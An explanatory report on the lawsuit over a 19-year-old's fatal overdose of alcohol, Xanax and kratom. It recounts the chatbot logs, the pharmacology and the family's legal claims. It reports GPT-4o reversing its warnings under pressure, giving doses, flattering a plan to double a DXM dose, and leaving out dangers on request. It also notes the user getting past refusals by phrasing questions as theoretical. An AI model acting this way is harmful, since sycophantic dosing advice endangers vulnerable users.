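# The Sam Nelson overdose lawsuit against OpenAI

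## The death, the drugs and the people involved

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old college student, died at his family's home in San Jose, California, on May 31, 2025, from a combination of alcohol, the prescription sedative Xanax and kratom, a plant product with opioid-like effects. Hours earlier, he had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, whether Xanax would ease the nausea he felt after taking kratom. On May 12, 2026, his mother, Leila Turner-Scott, and his stepfather, Angus Scott, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court. They allege that he died because he followed the chatbot's advice. OpenAI called the situation heartbreaking and said that the conversations took place on an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026).

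ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022, is a program that writes replies to what users type, using statistical patterns learned from a very large body of text. GPT-4o is one of the models, or underlying systems, that have produced those replies. OpenAI released it on May 13, 2024 and retired it in February 2026. Sam had already been using ChatGPT for about a year when GPT-4o, the model his family blames, came out.

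### Sam Nelson and his family

Most of what the public knows about Sam's life comes from his mother and his chat logs, published in SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026), the investigation that first reported his death. He finished high school in spring 2023 and started that fall at the University of California, Merced, where he studied psychology and got good grades. His mother described him as easygoing, with a big group of friends and a love of video games, especially the online fighting game Brawlhalla. *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026), a detailed summary of the complaint in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, also reports that he was minoring in writing and had a cat named Simba.

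The logs show a side of him that his family knew much less about. He was dealing with anxiety and depression, and SFGATE concluded from the conversations that he was using drugs heavily to medicate himself. Turner-Scott knew that her son used ChatGPT for homework and as a productivity tool, but she said in an interview for CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* that she did not know he consulted it about drugs. According to PPC Land's summary of the complaint, the parents recall thinking of ChatGPT as a kind of advanced search engine. They allege that Sam once told his mother it "had to be right" because it had access to everything on the internet.

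Reports disagree about how far Nelson had got in his studies. SFGATE reported that he was home for the summer after his sophomore (second) year. PPC Land reported that he had just finished his freshman year, and CBS News likewise called him a rising sophomore. SFGATE's account fits the other dates better, because a student who enrolled in the fall of 2023 would ordinarily have completed two academic years by May 2025.

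Turner-Scott is an attorney. Angus Scott is Sam's stepfather, though news stories often call the two plaintiffs Sam's parents. CBS News described the plaintiffs in May 2026 as a Texas couple, so they have evidently left San Jose since the death.

### The last days

In May 2025 Sam told his mother that he was struggling with alcohol. One passage in SFGATE also mentions drugs, but another mentions only alcohol, so it is unclear how much he told her about his drug use. On Friday, May 30, they went to a local clinic run by Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care provider. Sam had a health screening and got a phone number to book a psychiatrist appointment. That evening his mother took him to Panda Express, his favorite restaurant, and afterward he stayed up late playing video games.

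He asked about Xanax and nausea early on Saturday. SFGATE, working from the logs, put the question at 12:21 a.m. *After deaths, lawsuits against AI companies test a new strategy* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, put the exchange at around 3 a.m. Time zones may explain the difference, since 12:21 a.m. in California is 3:21 a.m. in New York, but this is a guess.

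At about 1:45 that afternoon, Turner-Scott went to Sam's room to see if he wanted anything from Costco. She assumed he was still asleep, but he was not breathing and his lips were blue. She pounded on his chest to try to restart his heart while Scott called 911. An ambulance came, and about half an hour later a paramedic told her they could do nothing more.

Some later coverage puts the discovery a day late. Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT’s Advice Led to Son’s Overdose Death* dates the last exchange to May 31 and says Turner-Scott found her son "the next day", while IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Told a 19-Year-Old How to Mix Drugs* says she found him the next morning. The error probably arose because the conversation took place after midnight, when it was still Friday night for Sam. SFGATE places the discovery on the afternoon of May 31, with a specific hour and an account from the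 person who opened the door, and the complaint, as summarized by PPC Land, gives the same afternoon. Roughly thirteen hours therefore passed between the 12:21 a.m. question and anyone checking on him. Nobody has publicly established when in that period he died.

### Kratom, 7-OH and Xanax

Kratom comes from the leaves of *Mitragyna speciosa*, a tropical tree native to Southeast Asia. The leaves act as a stimulant in low doses and a sedative in high ones, according to the Virginia Department of Health's *FDA Reports Some Pain Products Contain Hidden Ingredients*. Descriptions of kratom in coverage of the case can therefore seem to conflict. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death* calls it a supplement sold as an energy booster, whereas SFGATE classes it with Xanax as a central nervous system depressant. Both descriptions can be right, but the depressant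 effect is what matters for someone who has taken a large dose.

People take kratom to lift their mood, treat pain or reduce cravings for stronger opioids. The FDA, the US drug regulator, has warned that it affects the same opioid receptors in the brain as morphine and may expose users to addiction. The agency also lists liver toxicity and seizures among kratom's risks. The FDA has approved no drug that contains kratom, but American shops sell it without a prescription or advice from a pharmacist.

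Kratom leaves contain two main psychoactive chemicals, mitragynine and 7-hydroxymitragynine, or 7-OH. Some manufacturers sell concentrated 7-OH as gummies and drink shots through websites, smoke shops and gas stations. The FDA consumer notice *Products Containing 7-OH Can Cause Serious Harm* describes these products as potent opioids. They are much stronger than ordinary kratom, so a person used to one cannot safely judge a dose of the other. SFGATE raised the possibility that Sam had taken 7-OH on his last night.

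The federal government moved to control 7-OH only after Nelson's death. On July 1, 2026, the DEA (2026), the federal agency that enforces drug law, filed notice that it intended to temporarily place 7-OH above a certain threshold in Schedule I, the strictest category of controlled drug, for substances with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. The plan does not cover the kratom plant or products made from it as long as their 7-OH content stays below set limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026). The DEA followed with a proposed rule dated October 14, 2026.

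Xanax is a brand name for alprazolam, which doctors prescribe for anxiety and panic attacks. It is a benzodiazepine, a type of sedative that strengthens the effect of GABA, a chemical messenger that makes nerve cells in the brain less active. Alcohol acts partly on the same system. Opioids instead act on the brainstem cells that set the rhythm of breathing, and they dull the reflex that makes a person breathe harder when carbon dioxide builds up in the blood.

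This slowing of brain activity is called central nervous system depression. A moderate dose of one depressant usually leaves the breathing reflex intact enough that a sleeper who runs short of oxygen will stir or gasp. Several depressants together can weaken the drive to breathe and sedate the person too deeply to wake up. Breathing then becomes slow and shallow, blood oxygen falls, and eventually the heart stops. Users cannot easily judge the danger from experience, because amounts they have survived separately may kill them in combination. The outcome can also vary from one night to the next. According to the logs, Sam had mixed kratom and Xanax about two weeks earlier and recovered. DoubleBlind's *ChatGPT’s Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen’s Overdose* notes that combining alcohol, Xanax and kratom is known to raise the risk of respiratory depression.

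A toxicology report, which the family received a couple of weeks after the death, attributed it to the combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, SFGATE reported. The mixture likely depressed his central nervous system, which led to asphyxiation. The blue lips his mother saw are consistent with that explanation, since lips turn blue when the blood carries too little oxygen. The report did not single out any one of the three substances as the cause.

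The family's lawyers describe the death as an accidental overdose in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, as does a Reuters report, Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). The logs support this description because they show Sam repeatedly trying to find out how to take drugs without overdosing, starting with his first recorded question about kratom in November 2023. In the best-known earlier suit against OpenAI, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued over his suicide. Sam's family argues instead that he wanted to stay safe and trusted the wrong source.

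### How the case became public

Turner-Scott at first blamed the drugs. The week after the toxicology report arrived, she opened Sam's computer to look for contact details for some of his friends and saw a ChatGPT conversation. "I'm reading this, and I'm like, is this real?" she said later in the New York Times story that The Star carried. She spent more than 40 hours in the account, sometimes stopping for days because she found it too painful. She believed her son would have hated her reading it.

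Turner-Scott gave the logs to SFGATE, a San Francisco news site, whose reporters reviewed 18 months of them. *Incident 1370* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of harms involving AI systems, dates the story to January 5, 2026. The New York Post and Fox News then ran their own versions. Turner-Scott hoped publicity would warn other people against relying on chatbots for medical information and alert OpenAI that its safeguards were failing. She told SFGATE she did not have the energy to sue.

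Journalists had read and quoted the chat logs before the family sued, so the main outline of the conversations does not depend on what lawyers selected. It still depends on one account and on the person who supplied it, who is now a plaintiff. The complaint adds screenshots from April 2023 to the morning of the death, but these are exhibits for one side.

A message from Meetali Jain, a lawyer who runs the nonprofit Tech Justice Law, changed Turner-Scott's mind. Jain was one of the lawyers behind an earlier suit, the first to blame a chatbot company for the death of someone who used its product. Sewell Setzer III was a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after becoming obsessed with a chatbot on Character.AI. That case ended in a settlement. Turner-Scott and Scott were still reluctant. Turner-Scott, a lawyer herself, told the Times that she had often seen lawsuits benefit only the attorneys.

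According to The Star's reprint, Jain told them that OpenAI had made ChatGPT more engaging and less likely to follow the company's own safety guidelines during the period when Sam was using it. She also told them that OpenAI had just announced ChatGPT Health, a service that would let people upload their medical records and get personalized advice. She argued that publicity had not made the company change course, but a lawsuit might. She could point to Character.AI, which had changed its safety practices and barred children from its chatbots after the Setzer litigation.

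The couple filed suit on May 12, 2026, just over four months after the SFGATE story and almost a year after Sam's death. Their lawyers are from Tech Justice Law, the Social Media Victims Law Center (a firm that sues technology companies over harm to users) and a technology accountability project at Yale Law School. They are seeking money and a court order to halt ChatGPT Health, which was introduced after Sam's death.

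## What Sam Nelson asked ChatGPT and what it answered

No complete transcript of the main conversations appears to be public. Turner-Scott and SFGATE's reporters have had access to the chat logs, her lawyers have evidently worked from them, and OpenAI presumably has its own copy. Everyone else depends on the excerpts in SFGATE's story and the complaint.

The excerpts are a tiny sample of Sam's conversations with ChatGPT. According to PPC Land, graphs in the complaint show him sending a few dozen messages a month in early 2023 and about 1,400 a month, or nearly 50 a day, in the period before his death. Reporters and lawyers chose the excerpts while looking for advice about drugs, so the excerpts cannot show how often ChatGPT refused or gave him a sound warning instead.

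Much of what Nelson asked ChatGPT had nothing to do with drugs. Bloomberg Law reports that he began using it in 2023, as a high school senior, to ask about homework, computer problems and celebrity gossip. A screenshot from April 25, 2023 shows a question about current events and a rather impersonal answer. Later he asked about math, tattoos, religion, history and arguments with a friend. He also asked whether Zoloft, an antidepressant, could help him talk to his parents.

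### The early refusals

On Sunday, November 19, 2023, during his first semester at college, Sam asked ChatGPT how much kratom would give him a strong high. He said he had found little information online and wanted to be sure he didn't overdose. ChatGPT replied four seconds later: "I'm sorry, but I cannot provide information or guidance on using substances." It also directed him to a health care professional. Eleven seconds after that, SFGATE reported, he wrote "Hopefully I don't overdose then" and closed the browser tab.

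After the family sued, OpenAI cited this refusal in a statement to Scripps News, quoting almost the same sentence but with "substance abuse" in place of "using substances". Scripps News added that further prompts eventually produced the guidance. The November conversation ended with the refusal, and ChatGPT gave the advice in other conversations over the next year and a half.

According to PPC Land's summary of the complaint, Sam began asking ChatGPT in January 2024 how he could safely combine prescription pills, alcohol, nicotine and other drugs. Many of his questions began with phrases such as "will I be ok if". A screenshot dated April 9, 2024 shows ChatGPT still declining to answer questions about recreational drugs.

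### From refusal to advice

The family says the change began with GPT-4o, which OpenAI released about five weeks after that screenshot. *Parents say ChatGPT got their son killed with bad advice* (Roth, 2026) quotes their allegation that ChatGPT then "began to engage and advise Sam on safe drug use", with specific dosage information.

The public evidence fits this account but does not show exactly when the answers changed. On June 3, 2024, three weeks after the release, ChatGPT's memory, the feature that lets earlier conversations shape later answers, recorded that Sam had a substance use disorder. According to PPC Land, the complaint quotes the word "severe" from that record. On June 27 it recorded his interest in drug use. These entries don't show what advice ChatGPT was giving him. The first dated example of drug advice in PPC Land's timeline is from December 1, 2024, almost eight months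 after the April refusal, when ChatGPT set out the pros and cons of using one drug to come down from another, in sections with bold subheadings. SFGATE, whose reporters had the logs, described a change "over time" without giving a date. Why the answers changed is a separate dispute about the design of the model and its safeguards.

SFGATE concluded from the logs that Sam manipulated OpenAI's rules to get the information he wanted, often by presenting his questions as theoretical.

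Nelson knew that some of these combinations could kill. On December 9, 2024, he asked ChatGPT what amounts of Xanax and alcohol together would be fatal. SFGATE published the question but not the answer, so readers cannot tell whether ChatGPT refused, warned him or gave him figures.

On February 3, 2025, Sam asked ChatGPT whether he could safely take a large dose of Xanax with cannabis, because cannabis alone made him anxious. ChatGPT replied that it was not safe, in what SFGATE called "a stern wall of text". In a short exchange that followed, Sam softened the question, changing only how he described the amount. Within minutes of its warning, ChatGPT wrote "If you still want to try it" and recommended a type of cannabis and an upper limit for the Xanax.

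The conversations had become affectionate by then. A screenshot from September 3, 2024 includes the line "You're never alone". In another exchange, which SFGATE did not date, ChatGPT answered a question about mixing Xanax and alcohol, and Sam thanked it with "love you pookie". ChatGPT replied, "Love you too, stay safe out there, pookie!" with a blue heart. Turner-Scott said her son had really great friends but felt that ChatGPT was his best friend, the one he could count on at any time.

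By May 2025, Nelson was repeatedly asking ChatGPT about kratom and Xanax. On May 2, it offered him two programs for lowering his kratom tolerance, one labeled "Safest", and suggested other substances to ease the withdrawal. These included phenibut, a depressant that the FDA has not approved and that can itself cause addiction within days. On May 13, ChatGPT described how a Xanax high would unfold for someone of his weight and tolerance, hour by hour or in similar detail.

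The complaint also includes warnings from ChatGPT. Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose* describes an excerpt in which ChatGPT explained the dangers of taking cocaine, alcohol and diphenhydramine, a sedating antihistamine sold as Benadryl, in quick succession. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) reported repeated warnings that certain mixtures carried a "respiratory arrest risk". The family's lawyers accuse GPT-4o of acting as a "drug coach", according to Daily Journal's *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*. The excerpts support that description for some conversations, but ChatGPT also warned him that drug combinations could stop his breathing.

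### The emergency of May 17, 2025

Two weeks before Sam died, someone used his account to ask ChatGPT for help with a possible "Xanax overdose emergency". According to the log, a friend was typing because Sam's headache was too severe for him to type. The friend wrote that Sam had taken a very large number of Xanax tablets the night before. SFGATE called the dose "almost unbelievably large", but its report doesn't confirm the number of tablets.

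ChatGPT first answered, "You are in a life-threatening medical emergency." It said that even a fraction of that dose could kill someone and urged him to get help. SFGATE called this a textbook example of good advice.

The conversation continued for about ten hours as Sam asked more questions about drugs. ChatGPT repeatedly warned him that he was taking dangerous amounts, but it also advised him on reducing his tolerance to Xanax so that a single tablet would affect him strongly. That advice would be questionable for any heavy user, and this conversation had opened with a report of a massive Xanax overdose.

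At some point in those hours, ChatGPT also told him that Xanax could help with nausea caused by kratom. He asked about using Xanax this way on May 31, the night he died, though he may have thought of it himself or read about it elsewhere.

Later in the conversation, Sam appeared to have taken kratom and Xanax together. He asked whether the combination could blur his vision, and asked ChatGPT not to discuss the medical dangers because "I don't want to worry." ChatGPT mentioned central nervous system depression, but it also told him that "what you're feeling is normal under the influence of that combo" and that the blurriness would probably fade as the drugs wore off.

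Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that blurred vision could have been a sign that Sam's nervous system was beginning to shut down. He said that if Sam had asked him the question, he would have replied that he could not answer it without discussing the dangers, and that the worry was justified. ChatGPT named the right mechanism, but it treated Sam's wish not to worry as an instruction about what to leave out, and it never told him that he might be in the first stages of a fatal overdose.

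The drugs wore off and he survived, so ChatGPT's prediction was right. He had now mixed kratom and Xanax, felt strange, heard that this was normal and woken up the next day. Nobody can know how much that influenced him when he considered the same mixture again.

### The cough syrup conversation

ChatGPT's most enthusiastic messages in the published logs are about cough syrup. Sam was taking large amounts of a brand that contains dextromethorphan, or DXM, a cough suppressant that in high doses causes hallucinations and a feeling of detachment from the body. ChatGPT wrote him a regimen based on how intoxicated he wanted to be, using terms that SFGATE traced to drug discussions on Reddit. "Hell yes," it wrote in one chat, "let's go full trippy mode." It suggested a playlist with songs by Travis Scott and other psychedelic rap, and offered to help him adjust the trip for "maximum out-of-body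 dissociation".

Sam told ChatGPT that he would probably keep texting while the drug took effect, since he had "gotten stuck in a loop of asking you things". ChatGPT replied, "I'm here for it, so keep texting away." Nearly ten hours later, he said he might double the dose next time. ChatGPT told him that he was showing "good harm reduction instincts" and added, "You're doing this right."

Harm reduction means making drug use less dangerous for people who will not stop. A counselor who works this way might discuss doses, but would be unlikely to consider a plan to take twice as much a safety measure. ChatGPT used the language of harm reduction to approve a larger dose. Of the published exchanges, this one best supports the family's allegation, quoted by Bloomberg Law, that ChatGPT "began pushing increasingly dangerous amounts" of drugs. In the exchanges about Xanax, by contrast, it usually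 began with a warning and then made concessions.

SFGATE did not date this conversation but described it before the emergency of May 17, which suggests that it came first. PPC Land's timeline of the complaint puts it on May 26, 2025. The outlets seem to be describing the same exchange, because they report the same recommendation. If the date is right, ChatGPT praised Sam's plan for a bigger dose nine days after telling him that he was in a life-threatening emergency, and five days before he died. The date comes only from PPC Land, which apparently made at least one mistake about the final conversation.

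### The last exchange

The final conversation began with a question about 7-OH, the much stronger relative of kratom. Shortly before 12:21 a.m. on May 31, Sam told ChatGPT that he had taken 15 grams of kratom. PPC Land gives the figure as 15 milligrams, probably by mistake, since The Star also reports that he stated the amount in grams. According to the complaint, ChatGPT recognized that the dose was excessive and that Sam had built up a high tolerance.

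At 12:21 he asked, "Can xanax alleviate kratom induced nausea in small amounts?"

ChatGPT warned him that the combination was dangerous, SFGATE reported, and told him to take Xanax only if "you haven't taken other depressants like alcohol". It also gave him a reason beyond nausea to take Xanax, saying it could calm his body and "smooth out the tail end of the high". Under the heading "Your Best Move Right Now", it suggested sipping cold lemon water, lying down propped up, and taking 0.25 to 0.5 milligrams of Xanax only if his symptoms felt intense or he was anxious. Smolin said he would never recommend any dose of Xanax, or of another depressant, to someone who was using kratom.

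ChatGPT ended its reply by offering to help Sam "troubleshoot further" if he was still nauseous after an hour. One of the options it listed was a combination with Benadryl, which would have added another sedating drug. Neither SFGATE nor PPC Land reports that Sam wrote back.

Nausea after a large dose of a drug with opioid-like effects calls for questions before advice, most obviously whether Nelson had been drinking. The toxicology report later showed that he had, but no published excerpt shows him telling ChatGPT so that night, or ChatGPT asking. ChatGPT mentioned alcohol only as a condition, and left him to decide whether it applied to him, late at night and after a heavy dose of kratom. Given how the conversation had started, it might also have asked whether he had taken ordinary kratom or 7-OH, and whether anyone was with him. In the quoted text, it asked him to report only his symptoms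 and how bad the nausea was. Smolin saw the lack of follow-up questions as a general weakness of AI medical advice, and added that a chatbot cannot pick up on verbal cues or body language.

The family's complaint also alleges that ChatGPT did not urge him to get medical help, and nothing in SFGATE's excerpts contradicts this. Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Medical Advice That Allegedly Killed College Student*, reports the further allegation that ChatGPT told him to go to a "dark, quiet room". That advice would be harmless for an ordinary upset stomach, but it would make others less likely to notice if his breathing slowed in his sleep.

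It is unclear whether Nelson described symptoms more alarming than nausea. The family's lawyers claim, in the press release from Tech Justice Law, that ChatGPT "failed to recognize the physical indicators that Sam was dying". PPC Land's summary of the last day mentions blurred vision and hiccups, which can be a sign of shallow breathing. SFGATE places the blurred vision in the conversation of May 17 and does not mention hiccups. PPC Land may have merged that conversation with the events of the last day, or the complaint may describe a second episode that SFGATE left out. Nausea alone would have given ChatGPT much less evidence of danger than blurred vision and persistent hiccups.

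The Star quotes ChatGPT as writing "Be careful" and then recommending a dose "if you're gonna do it anyway", but neither phrase appears in SFGATE's excerpts. The outlets could be quoting different parts of one long answer, or Sam could have raised the subject twice. A second answer, nearly three hours after the first, would also explain why The Star gives a later time than SFGATE. Determining which explanation is right would require the full conversation with its timestamps.

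### Conflicting accounts of the warnings

Matthew Bergman, one of the family's lawyers, said in the press release that ChatGPT recommended a dangerous combination "without offering even the most basic warning that the mix could be fatal". Many people would take this to mean that ChatGPT gave no warning at all. CBS News went further, reporting in its summary of the suit that ChatGPT had told Sam kratom and Xanax were safe to take together.

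The published record supports neither of those versions. In the log, SFGATE's reporters found a warning about the combination and another about alcohol. News reports based on the complaint also mention warnings. Gizmodo reported that ChatGPT told Sam it could be dangerous to mix benzodiazepines such as Xanax with sedatives or opioids, and Harrison Dupré wrote that it noted the risk of mixing kratom and Xanax. So the family seems to concede in its complaint that ChatGPT gave him some warning.

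Bergman's sentence, read strictly, makes the narrower claim that ChatGPT never warned Sam that the mixture could be fatal. The complaint is closer to this claim. In a passage that Engadget quotes, the lawyers wrote that ChatGPT "did not tell Sam that this recommended combination would likely kill him". Nothing in the published parts of the final answer contradicts that, but a warning can be adequate without saying that death is likely.

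Evidence in the complaint itself complicates even the narrower claim. According to PPC Land, ChatGPT had told Sam earlier in the same conversation that mixing sedatives and benzodiazepines to reach a "nodding" state, a drowsy drifting in and out of consciousness, "is how people stop breathing". The lawyers cite this line to show that ChatGPT contradicted itself by later suggesting Xanax to someone who had taken a large dose of kratom. But the line also shows that Sam had read a warning that night that such mixtures can kill. The lawyers can fairly reply that ChatGPT was describing a general practice and did not repeat the warning when Sam asked about his own situation, which is when he needed it.

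The strength of the final warning is harder to judge than the coverage suggests. SFGATE reported that ChatGPT called the combination dangerous, The Star that it "might be unsafe", and Harrison Dupré that it could be risky. All three are paraphrasing, and the only words of warning any of them quotes directly from that exchange are "Be careful" and the condition about alcohol. A person deciding whether to take a pill might react quite differently to "dangerous" than to "might be unsafe", and the public doesn't know which is closer to what Sam read.

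In their press release, the lawyers also call the dosage recommendation "unprompted". Sam brought up Xanax himself that night and asked about small amounts, but he did not ask how much to take, at least in the question that SFGATE quotes. ChatGPT gave a dose and suggested Benadryl without being asked for either. Roth quotes the complaint's more careful wording, "otherwise unprompted". Two weeks earlier, ChatGPT had told Sam that Xanax relieved this kind of nausea, so it had at least encouraged the idea he was now asking about.

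The warning about alcohol is the best evidence in OpenAI's favor. It was clear and correct, and it applied to Sam, who had been drinking. SFGATE wrote that he "did not follow ChatGPT's advice" on this point. But ChatGPT also implied that someone who had taken a large dose of kratom could take a little Xanax if they had not been drinking. Smolin rejects that. If he is right, Sam could have followed the answer exactly and still taken a combination that no toxicologist like him would have recommended.

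## The family's case: defendants, claims and demands

In the complaint, quoted by Gizmodo, the family's lawyers wrote that "Sam died by taking the medical advice ChatGPT was programmed to provide." They allege that, to keep people using ChatGPT, OpenAI replaced a chatbot that refused to help Sam take drugs with one that helped him. These allegations have not been proven in court.

The complaint is 57 pages long and makes nine legal claims, according to PPC Land. Seven are standard in suits of this kind: design defect and failure to warn (each pleaded once as strict liability and once as negligence), violation of California's Unfair Competition Law, wrongful death, and a survival action. The Raine family's *First Amended Complaint* makes the same seven, as does Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a suit over another death.

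Sam's family added two more claims. One, for negligence, accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. The other, for negligent undertaking, is against Altman personally. A month later, the same lawyers included a similar pair of claims in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026).

### The defendants and the lawyers

The case is *Turner-Scott v. OpenAI Foundation*. Tech Justice Law's website lists four defendants: OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Holdings, OpenAI Group PBC and Altman. PPC Land adds a fifth, OpenAI OpCo. The cover of the Carrier complaint gives OpenAI OpCo as the former name of OpenAI Group PBC, so the two are probably the same company.

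OpenAI Foundation, formerly OpenAI, Inc., is the nonprofit at the top of the group. OpenAI Group PBC runs the business that develops and sells ChatGPT. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. OpenAI Holdings is a holding company in the same group. Altman was chief executive when OpenAI released GPT-4o.

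OpenAI formed the Group company on October 28, 2025, five months after Sam died, so the family sues it as a successor liable for the earlier companies' conduct. California courts generally hold a new company liable for an earlier company's wrongs if it is a mere continuation of that company, and a company that only changes its name or legal form keeps its debts. Successor liability is likely to be one of the easier things for the family to establish.

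Three groups represent the family: Tech Justice Law, whose executive director is Meetali Jain; the Social Media Victims Law Center, which Matthew Bergman founded in 2021; and the Tech Accountability & Competition Project, which David Dinielli supervises. The project is part of a Yale Law School clinic where students work on cases with outside organizations.

Bergman told Daily Journal that this was the first of several cases he had seen in which false medical or scientific information caused the harm. In other cases, he said, ChatGPT had coached users toward suicide or fed their delusions. In July 2026 the lawyers filed another suit over medical advice, Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026).

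### Design defect

Under strict product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm that a defective product causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. OpenAI can dispute whether ChatGPT is a product in this sense. If it is, the family can try to prove a design defect in either of the two ways the California Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect when using it in an intended or foreseeable way. The family can point to Sam's trust in ChatGPT's answers, and asking a chatbot a health question is plainly a foreseeable use.

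In 1994, in *Soule v. General Motors*, the court limited this test to products whose minimum safety people can judge from everyday experience. Anyone can say that a car should not explode while idling at a stoplight, but few people know how its frame should behave in a particular crash. The family's lawyers would want jurors to judge Sam's last conversation from everyday experience and conclude that a consumer product should not suggest a sedative to someone who has just reported taking too much of another depressant. OpenAI could reply that ordinary people have no settled idea of how a language model should handle drug questions, and that jurors would need experts to tell them.

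The risk-benefit test may suit the family better. Once the plaintiffs show that the design caused the harm, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A jury considers how serious and likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost with it.

The family has unusually good evidence that a safer design was feasible, because OpenAI had already sold one. The April 2024 screenshot shows ChatGPT refusing to answer Sam's drug question, so the lawyers do not need an expert to describe a hypothetical chatbot that would refuse. In the Raine case, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes, the plaintiffs relied on OpenAI's restrictions in other areas, such as the automatic refusal of some requests that would infringe copyright. Sam's family can point to refusals of drug questions.

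Other families also treat the arrival of GPT-4o as the turning point. *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), an alert from the law firm McGuireWoods, describes the suit over the death of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old. His family alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o.

PPC Land reports that the complaint identifies five features of GPT-4o as dangerous:

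- **Memory.** OpenAI allegedly turned this on by default. The family says ChatGPT used its stored note about Sam's substance use disorder to personalize its drug advice, when it should have backed away or sent him to professionals.
- **A humanlike manner.** ChatGPT spoke in the first person, expressed empathy and promised to be available at any time. The lawyers argue that this made Sam less critical of what it told him.
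- **Sycophancy**, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy or safety. They allege that even mild displeasure from Sam was enough to make ChatGPT reverse its position.
- **A compressed context window.** The context window is the amount of earlier conversation that a model can take into account when it writes a reply. The lawyers say that OpenAI kept it narrow, so earlier warnings and refusals dropped out of view.
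- **Prompts to keep talking.** They allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to lengthen conversations, which deepened Sam's dependence on it.

The first and fourth features make a stronger argument together. If the family is right, ChatGPT kept a lasting record of Sam's drug use and tastes but did not retain its own objections. Each new conversation would then have started with his drug use as a given and with less and less to suggest that he should stop. The family's lawyers will need OpenAI's internal records to show that the system worked this way.

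### Failure to warn

To prove the strict liability version of this claim, the family must show that ChatGPT posed a substantial danger in foreseeable use, and that OpenAI knew of the danger or could have known from the scientific knowledge of the time. They must also show that ordinary users would not have recognized the danger, that OpenAI did not adequately warn of it, and that the lack of an adequate warning was a substantial factor in the death. For the negligence version, they must show that a reasonably careful company would have warned users.

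A manufacturer's main duty is to warn about its own product. OpenAI made ChatGPT, not the kratom or the Xanax, so the danger it had to disclose was that ChatGPT could give confident, personal and dangerously wrong advice about those drugs. Most of the coverage instead concerns what ChatGPT told Sam about them.

On this reading, the claim survives even if ChatGPT's warnings about the drugs were fairly good. A user who reads a correct warning followed by a specific dose may assume the dose already takes the warning into account. The family could argue that OpenAI needed to warn users against that assumption. Their evidence that ordinary users did not see the danger includes Sam's trust in ChatGPT and his parents' lack of concern about it.

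The weak point in the family's case is whether another warning would have changed anything, since Sam had ignored several. But he kept asking how to avoid an overdose, so a clear statement that ChatGPT could not safely answer that question might have influenced him when general warnings about drugs had not.

### Negligence

The negligence claims concern OpenAI's conduct rather than the product. The family must prove that OpenAI owed Sam a duty of care, that it failed to act as a reasonably careful company would have, and that this failure was a substantial factor in his death. These claims could matter a great deal if a judge decides that ChatGPT is not a product, because a company can also be negligent in providing a service.

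The lawyers wrote that such detailed medical advice "ran contrary to OpenAI's own safety metrics", according to Bloomberg Law. Jurors may take a company's internal rules as a sign that it understood the risk, though those rules don't settle what the law requires of it. The lawyers also argue that "any licensed medical professional would have recognized" the combination as deadly, according to Daily Journal.

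The stored note about Sam's disorder could be powerful evidence because it suggests that OpenAI's system held information about his vulnerability nearly a year before he died. OpenAI can answer that no employee ever saw the note. A court would then have to decide whether a company "knows" what its software has recorded about a customer. The family's argument would be much simpler if an employee had written the note.

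Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars a company that developed or used an AI system from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI could still argue that its design was reasonable or that the advice did not cause the death. It might also argue that the statute does not apply to events in May 2025, before it took effect.

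### The case against Altman

The family alleges that Altman personally cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o. According to PPC Land's summary of the complaint, OpenAI had planned to release the model later in 2024, but Altman moved the launch to May 13 after learning that Google would announce new versions of Gemini, its rival AI system, on May 14. The change allegedly reduced months of planned safety evaluation to about a week. Bergman described it as "about 10 days of testing" in his interview with Daily Journal.

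The lawyers also allege that safety staff asked for more time for red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and that Altman personally overruled them. They quote an employee who said that OpenAI planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe, and that it "basically failed at the process". OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses severe risks from its models, later called the schedule "squeezed". In the family's press release from Tech Justice Law, Dinielli said that Altman "circumvented his own company's safety procedures to be first to market".

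California does not make executives liable for a company's wrongs just because they run it. In the leading case, *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), a woman installed outdoor lights at her condominium after a burglary, and the association's board ordered her to disconnect them. An intruder raped and robbed her that night. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the directors individually for negligence.

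Under the court's rule, a director is liable only if he authorized, directed or took part in the wrongful conduct, or carelessly failed to deal with a hazard that he controlled and knew or should have known about. The plaintiff must also show that a prudent person with the same knowledge would have acted differently. California courts apply similar principles to corporate officers. A general complaint that Altman set a bad tone at OpenAI would fail this test. An order to go ahead over the objections of safety staff might pass it, so the allegation that he overruled them "directly" is very important.

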